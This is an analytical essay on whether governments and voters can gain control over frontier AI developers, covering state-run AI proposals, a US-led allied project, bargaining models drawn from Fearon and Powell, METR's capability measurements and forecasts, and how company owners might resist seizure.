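In September 2026 the Five Star Movement, an Italian opposition party, called for "state-run artificial intelligence" to protect public institutions from the power of large technology companies. Il Foglio's *Governments are no longer Big Tech's worst nightmare* (2026) objects that the slogan combines two different aims. One is for the state to fund, build or run AI models. The other is to keep Italian data under Italian control and make AI systems secure and open to inspection, which private Italian or European companies could also do.

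Italy could not nationalise frontier AI, because it has no frontier developer to take over. Under the proposal, which covers public institutions, the state would mainly replace private companies as the supplier of AI to its own ministries, courts and schools. It could build on Minerva, a small language model that researchers at Sapienza University in Rome trained on a public supercomputer in 2024. Parliament could then decide what data the model used and what it was allowed to do in a tax office. Italians who used ChatGPT at work would still depend on decisions by OpenAI and the American government.

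### A joint project led by Washington

In a paper posted online in 2025, Belfield proposes that the United States and its democratic allies build frontier AI together with private companies. The partners would share the cost of a large computing centre and start with a pilot. If the pilot went well, they would buy each new generation of chips to train a more powerful model. Chipmakers could sell their best chips to the partnership first, or eventually only to the partnership, so rival developers would have to join or settle for smaller models. Licensed companies or agencies in each country would provide access to the results.

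Belfield compares this plan with a private project and a purely national one on seven criteria. He ranks the joint project first on five, including legitimacy and resistance to misuse, second on security, and last on feasibility. These rankings are his own judgments. He argues that involving several democratic governments would make a rash or abusive decision less likely, because American officials would have to explain their plans to partners who could object or leave.

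But the allies would probably have no vote. Belfield considers three voting rules: unanimity, a majority of countries, and a majority weighted by financial contributions. He expects the United States to reject all three because it might face deadlock or be outvoted. Instead, he expects it to consult its allies and make the final decision itself. The computers would be in the United States, protected by American security agencies. Dutch voters could influence their own government, but the American government could ignore any objection it raised.

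America's allies would have the most leverage before joining a US-led project. Once they had paid for computers on American soil, they would lose access if they left, and the United States would keep the machines. The Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan make essential parts of the chip supply chain, while Canada, France and Scandinavia can offer energy. Belfield suggests that the allies could threaten to build a project without the United States, but he doubts the threat would be very credible, because those in East Asia rely on the United States for defence against China.

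Two precedents support this concern. Britain and Canada contributed research and scientists to the American atomic bomb project, but the United States gave them no part in its decisions and denied them the bomb after the war. In 2019 it expelled Turkey from the F-35 fighter programme for buying Russian air defences, although Turkey had helped to pay for and build the aircraft. The June 2026 order also made no exception for allies, which suggests that Washington is not yet ready to share control of frontier models with them.

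### Can any of this change the models themselves?

| Measure | Could it change how a leading developer trains its next model? |
|---|---|
| EU market rules | Yes, if the company would rather change its model everywhere than lose European sales |
| Stakes in Sarvam or Mistral | No, unless they become leading developers |
| Public models and computers | Very little, apart from some competition |
| Data centres on national soil | Only if the developer badly needs them |
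| Allied partnership | Only if Washington agrees |

EU rules have the best chance of changing the models that developers sell elsewhere, because training separate models for different markets is expensive. A developer that had to make its model safer for Europe might sell the safer version everywhere, and European voters would then have influenced a system that their governments do not own. But companies can also add restrictions only for European users or delay a release there. In July 2024 Meta said it would not offer the EU its next models that could process images, citing uncertainty about the rules.

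Allies could put more direct pressure on developers through the chip supply. Only ASML makes the machines needed to print the most advanced chips, and the Dutch government already controls exports of those machines. If it blocked exports to factories that make chips for American developers, it could slow frontier AI without owning any of it. The effect would take years, though, because the factories could keep using their existing machines. The United States could also retaliate, since ASML needs American components and the Netherlands depends on American military protection.

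Local control is still enough for many of the things voters want. A parliament can ban AI surveillance by its own police, protect workers from automated dismissal and tax a foreign company's local sales. A public fund can also buy shares in foreign developers, as Abu Dhabi's investment company MGX has done with OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. As with Norway's fund, that would bring in some of the profits but little control over the companies. Local laws also offer little protection from dangers that cross borders. If a model trained in California helped someone elsewhere to make a biological weapon, a German ban on selling the model would not make Germans much safer.

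## Would voters act before they lost the means to?

American voters can still elect a Congress and a president with the power to take over an AI company. Voters may lose that ability if AI makes workers, taxpayers and soldiers less necessary. People who expect to become weaker have a reason to act early, even if they lose a lot by doing so. Political scientists have studied this mainly in wars between states.

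### Why promises may not prevent a fight

War is destructive, so two rational governments should usually be able to find a deal that both prefer to fighting. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (James Fearon, 1995) gives the commitment problem as one reason they sometimes fail. A state that is growing stronger can offer its neighbour generous terms today, but no court can stop it from demanding better terms for itself later. The neighbour may therefore attack while it still has a good chance of winning.

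The declining state can reason like this even if it doesn't expect an invasion. Fearon writes that it fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger. He thinks the growth of Russia's army made German leaders more willing to risk war in 1914, though it did not cause the war by itself.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, shows that the same mechanism can explain coups and civil wars. It is also the basis of Acemoglu and Robinson's account of the vote, in which the poor would not trust a promise of money alone. The side that is stronger for now compares what it can secure by using its power today with the most its opponent can credibly offer, which is everything there is to share today plus whatever the opponent will be unable to take back later. If using its power would secure more, no bargain will hold.

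Unlike states, voters and companies are subject to courts. But Powell points out that the problem also arises inside countries, for example because one Congress cannot bind the next.

### A two-period example

Suppose AI yields income of 100 now and another 100 later. A takeover today would give the public 70% of both amounts but cost it 15 in disruption and legal fights. The public could instead leave the owners in control and bargain for a share. The owners could then give the public at most all 100 now, plus whatever the public could still make them pay later.

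| | Now | Later | Cost | Public's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover | 70 | 70 | 15 | 125 |
| Best bargain if the public can enforce 10 later | 100 | 10 | 0 | 110 |
| Best bargain if the public can enforce 40 later | 100 | 40 | 0 | 140 |

If the public can enforce only 10 later, it should take over now. The owners might sincerely promise 40, but nothing would make them pay it. If the public can enforce 40, both sides can do better than under a takeover, which would leave the owners with 60. For instance, they could agree on 130 for the public and 70 for the owners. The dividing line is 25, where the best bargain is worth as much as a takeover.

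The threshold changes if most of the income comes later, as AI companies expect. If the income is 20 now and 180 later, a takeover is still worth 125 to the public, but the owners can hand over only 20 today. For a bargain to match a takeover, the public would have to be able to enforce a claim to 105 of the later 180. A company that does not yet make a profit cannot buy off voters with cash, so it would have to give them a secure claim on its future income.

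The example also assumes that a public owner would keep sharing the income. If officials took control and passed on only 20 in the second period, the takeover would be worth 75 to voters, far less than even the weak bargain. If voters could enforce payment of 10 from private owners, they would need at least 55 of the later 100 from state-owned AI to make a takeover worthwhile. They therefore have to judge whether they could hold both the government and the company to their promises.

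Powell finds that shifts in power can lead to war when they are large and sudden. He describes another of Fearon's models, in which a state gives up territory piece by piece. If each piece only slightly changes the military balance, the losing state never fights, because each time it does just as well by conceding. Voters could lose their leverage in the same way if AI replaced them slowly. They might always have a good reason to accept one more compromise, and so never reach a point where nationalising AI seemed worth it.

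### What could voters still enforce later?

Anything that raises the later amount makes a takeover less necessary. In *Controlling the capital after AGI*, Trammell and Ho (2026) rank proposals for sharing AI's wealth by how much control they give people over the machines and companies that produce it. A basic income gives the least, because people can defend it only by voting for politicians who will tax the companies. A public fund can also collect dividends and vote as a shareholder, even if the company moves abroad. Citizens who own shares individually can vote them without relying on the government. To give people the most control, Trammell and Ho imagine giving citizens switches that could shut down part of the equipment.

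| Promise to the public | What it could enforce later | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Cash payments | As much as the state can still tax | Congress ends the payments, or companies avoid the tax |
| Shares without votes | Its part of any dividend | The company pays no dividend or issues many new shares |
| Shares with votes | Dividends and some choice of directors | Founders' special shares, or managers who ignore the board |
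| Lasting audit rights | Early knowledge of broken promises | The company hides evidence, or nobody acts on it |
| Switches on equipment | A costly interruption | The owners build around the switches |

All but the last depend heavily on courts. In the example, a 25% stake that the company could neither dilute nor ignore would by itself bring the public to the dividing line, provided the company paid out its income. If the stake carried no votes, it might be worth nothing, because the owners could keep all the profits inside the company.

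Trammell and Ho also warn against assuming that cash payments must collapse. They point to the support that elderly and disabled people already receive. However, the governments that pay it still need workers.

Anthropic's arrangement with METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, shows why a right to audit should be in law. METR worked inside the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026, with access to staff interviews, information about training and computing power, and results from unreleased models. But Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information and removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful. The company said the details could help other developers speed up. That may be true, but voters cannot check the conclusions, and Anthropic could decline to invite METR back.

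### Is a small stake a settlement or a way to buy time?

Sam Altman's reported offer of 5% of each leading company would give the public 5 in each period of the example, or 10 in total, far less than the 125 it could get by a takeover. A company that expected to grow stronger would gain from any offer that postponed a fight over control, and this one would cost it little.

*The Politics of Jobless Prosperity*, an essay from May 2026, compares the AI companies' plans for sharing wealth to "a settlement offer from one party to a negotiation that has not yet begun". It argues that lasting social contracts come from conflict between groups with real power. President Franklin Roosevelt's advisers, for example, designed the New Deal under pressure from strikes and more radical rivals. People who lose their jobs to AI would probably accept the 5% and then ask for more, so the offer would bind neither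 side, even if Altman made it sincerely.

A small stake could still be useful as a first step towards a larger one. Noema's *Here's How To Share AI's Future Wealth* argues that modest investments made before wealth is concentrated can shift more power than later redistribution, which meets more resistance. *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (2025) also suggests, based on a model, that the public gains more from raising its share of AI income from low to moderate than from going on to full nationalisation. Both arguments support a lasting share well above 5% more than they support seizure.

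*The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* suggests that companies agree now to share profits and compensate workers automatically if unemployment rises by a set amount. This would avoid adopting a costly policy for a disaster that might never happen. But the companies would have to pay just when they needed the public least. To address this, they could place voting shares with an independent trustee today, with orders to hand them to the public once official statistics showed that unemployment had risen by the set amount.

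### How fast is AI improving?

Voters have less time to obtain such commitments if AI is improving quickly. METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes in half of its attempts. It had been doubling about every four months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) describes METR's latest tests, which include much longer and more open-ended tasks.

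AI models continued to improve exponentially on some tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). They were weaker at work that required judgement. METR asked the models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

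Even on checkable tasks, some doublings of the time horizon are harder to achieve than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models. He found that between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for AI. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

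METR's study of Anthropic, published on 5 November, caused more alarm. METR estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, Infobae reports. It attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, but was very uncertain about that share. It saw no major obstacle to further progress in the next twelve months, but said it was not confident about that either.

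The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, responded by bringing its forecasts forward. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a superhuman AI researcher to arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows progress. They define this as the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, the member who expected the fastest progress had given this a 50% chance of happening before 2029. In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, had already made their forecast for an easier milestone, the automation of programming, more than a year earlier. Since these forecasts changed so much within a few months, they could also move later again.

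Mowshowitz, who also expects fast progress, puts the chance of such a researcher in 2027 at somewhat below 50%. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he advises against any plan that depends on the decisive events happening, or not happening, in 2027.

Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, doubts the forecasts. He argues that records of how OpenAI and Google use AI internally show it handling much shorter tasks than the benchmarks imply, because real work is messier. From June to October 2026, the length of tasks that OpenAI's models could complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly than the forecasts predicted. Naam had little comparable data from Anthropic, so the two sides are partly describing different companies. His evidence is probably the better guide to when AI could replace most workers, while METR's is probably better for judging when AI could speed up its own development.

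### The American calendar to January 2029

| Date | What happens in American politics |
|---|---|
| 3 January 2027 | The Congress elected in November 2026 takes office |
| Rest of 2027 | No national election |
| 7 November 2028 | Voters choose a president, the House and about a third of the Senate |
| 3 January 2029 | The next Congress takes office |
| 20 January 2029 | The next president takes office |

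From the start of December 2026, Americans who want a different president to sign an AI law must wait almost 26 months, until the end of January 2029. By then, the time horizon would grow more than sixtyfold if it kept doubling every four months, or a little over fourfold if it doubled every year. If a superhuman AI researcher arrived in mid-2027, the officials already in office would have to deal with it for a year and a half.

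Democratic governments could act quickly if they wanted to, as Britain did when it nationalised Northern Rock within days. But voters have not yet given them much reason to. *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* reports that AI was not among Americans' twenty most important issues, and that at most 1% named it as their top concern in an April poll. The essay predicts a real backlash only once unemployment has risen by two percentage points and people blame AI. In recent elections, the president's party has lost about one point of the vote for each extra point of unemployment.

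A two-point rise in the unemployment rate would put about 3.4 million more Americans out of work. Nearly everyone else would still have a job, so a general strike would still do great damage. On this prediction, the public would start to demand drastic action long before it lost its economic leverage. But if unemployment jumped in early 2027, voters would have to wait more than a year and a half for a national election.

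A small group could also use AI to seize power while most people still had jobs, so voters would get no warning from the unemployment rate. *Concentration risk is probably more important than alignment* describes a simulation in which the time for democratic action runs out around 2027. But the simulation is one author's model, and the author expects parts of it to be wrong.

To add uncertainty about the pace to the two-period example, suppose that the public will later be able to enforce only 10 with probability p, and 40 otherwise. The best bargain is then worth 140 − 30p on average, so a takeover is better only if p is above 50%. A superhuman AI researcher in 2027 would not by itself reduce what the public can enforce to 10, because the country might still need its workers and soldiers for years. Someone could therefore accept the fastest forecasts of AI research and still prefer a bargain.

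### Would rivals and free models prevent exclusive control?

No developer has kept a secure lead. In early September 2026, models from OpenAI and Anthropic shared first place on an index by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, and by the end of the month Anthropic led alone. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) describes the view that nothing fundamental stops one developer from overtaking another. While that remains true, a government can buy from a competitor to punish a company for breaking its promises, which increases how much the public can enforce.

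Competition also makes it harder to slow down. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two companies that each choose how fast to develop AI. Once the more advanced company passes a safe level, both risk a disaster that would end their profits for good. The trailing company adds nothing to this risk until it catches up, so it has little reason to wait. If the leading companies agreed to slow down, voters would gain time. But critics cited in the paper fear that government intervention would mainly protect the leading companies' profits.

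Open-weight models also limit exclusive control. In October 2025 the research institute Epoch AI estimated that the best of them trailed the leading models by about three months on average. Newer scores suggest a sizeable gap but are hard to convert into months. In September 2026 Artificial Analysis gave Claude Opus 5.5 a score of 58, while Xiaomi claimed 46.3 for its open model MiMo-V2.6-Pro, according to SiliconANGLE. In early December, Mowshowitz assumed in *AI #197* that American companies' closed models had a large lead.

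If the leading developers now improve twice as fast as before, an open model that trails them by three months is as far behind as one that trailed by six months used to be. The published scores also leave out models that companies use only internally. An open model is also of limited use without computers to run it. A city council could download one and run a few copies, while its developer might run millions. Open models would help an opposition party or a newspaper detect wrongdoing, but they would not give either equal power.

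The spread of AI would weaken a nationalised company too. If a government took over Anthropic alone, it would own one competitor among several, and competition would reduce the profits it could share with the public. Barnett and Scher (2025) explain in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* that a dominant American national project would have to bring in other developers, stay ahead of other countries and keep advanced AI from terrorists. The Cairo Review warns that customers who feared American officials could also switch to open models, especially Chinese ones.

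Nationalisation would therefore give a government the most control over AI when a few companies were far ahead, which is also when exclusive private control would be most dangerous. If good models were available everywhere, a government would gain less by nationalising and have less reason to fear any single owner. It could still take over the data centres, but it could not recall a dangerous model that people had already downloaded.

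### What if voters have decades?

Several kinds of evidence suggest AI will change the economy slowly. American factories took about forty years to reorganise around electric motors after the first power stations opened. According to *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity*, economists surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute expected unemployment of around 5%, and only 6% in both 2030 and 2050 even if AI improved rapidly. But they disagreed widely about how many people would still be looking for work by then.

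If they are right, Americans will hold many elections while employers and governments still need them. Voters could first try a tax, see whether the companies paid it, and keep nationalisation as a last resort. An early takeover would look like a mistake, because the public would have paid for the companies and given officials more power for protection it did not need.

More time would help only if voters used it to obtain rights they could enforce later. In Fearon's model of territory lost piece by piece, the weaker state has plenty of time but still gives way at every step. Slow change would give voters more chances to notice that their leverage was shrinking, but less reason to make AI their most urgent issue at any one election.

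### Owners can act early too

The same logic applies to the owners. Fearon compares states that fear a surprise attack to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace but can't trust each other not to shoot first. Company owners who expected a seizure could prepare for it while Congress was still debating. In the example, if their preparations raised the cost of a takeover from 15 to more than 30, a takeover would be worse for the public than even the weak bargain. Politicians who threatened seizure for years without acting could end up with neither a takeover nor a good deal.

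Moving abroad is the most obvious response. In late 2025 Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, reportedly moved some of their companies out of California because of a proposed tax on billionaires living there. Moving an AI developer out of the United States would be much harder. A company that moves its legal home abroad generally remains American for tax purposes if its old shareholders still own at least 80% of it. The government could also restrict exports of chips and model weights. Some researchers might still leave, perhaps for a country without elections.

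Owners would more likely stay and make themselves harder to remove. They could give founders more shareholder votes, store copies of the weights in several countries, or sign long contracts that left ministries dependent on their systems. They could also offer the president favours in return for protection from Congress. Each step would be a reasonable defence against seizure, but it would also leave voters less able to enforce their decisions later, which would strengthen the case for seizing the company sooner.

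Fearon notes that a rising state can sometimes escape this trap by giving away part of its new strength. In the nineteenth century, European powers that gained territory were expected to let their rivals gain some too, and sometimes did. An AI company could do something similar by giving a public body voting shares and a permanent right to inspect its models. Mowshowitz reports that Amodei has set out what he thinks AI legislation should include, and that OpenAI has agreed to some form of outside evaluators inside the company. Evaluators can tell the public what a company is doing, but they lack the power over its decisions that voting shares would give a public body.
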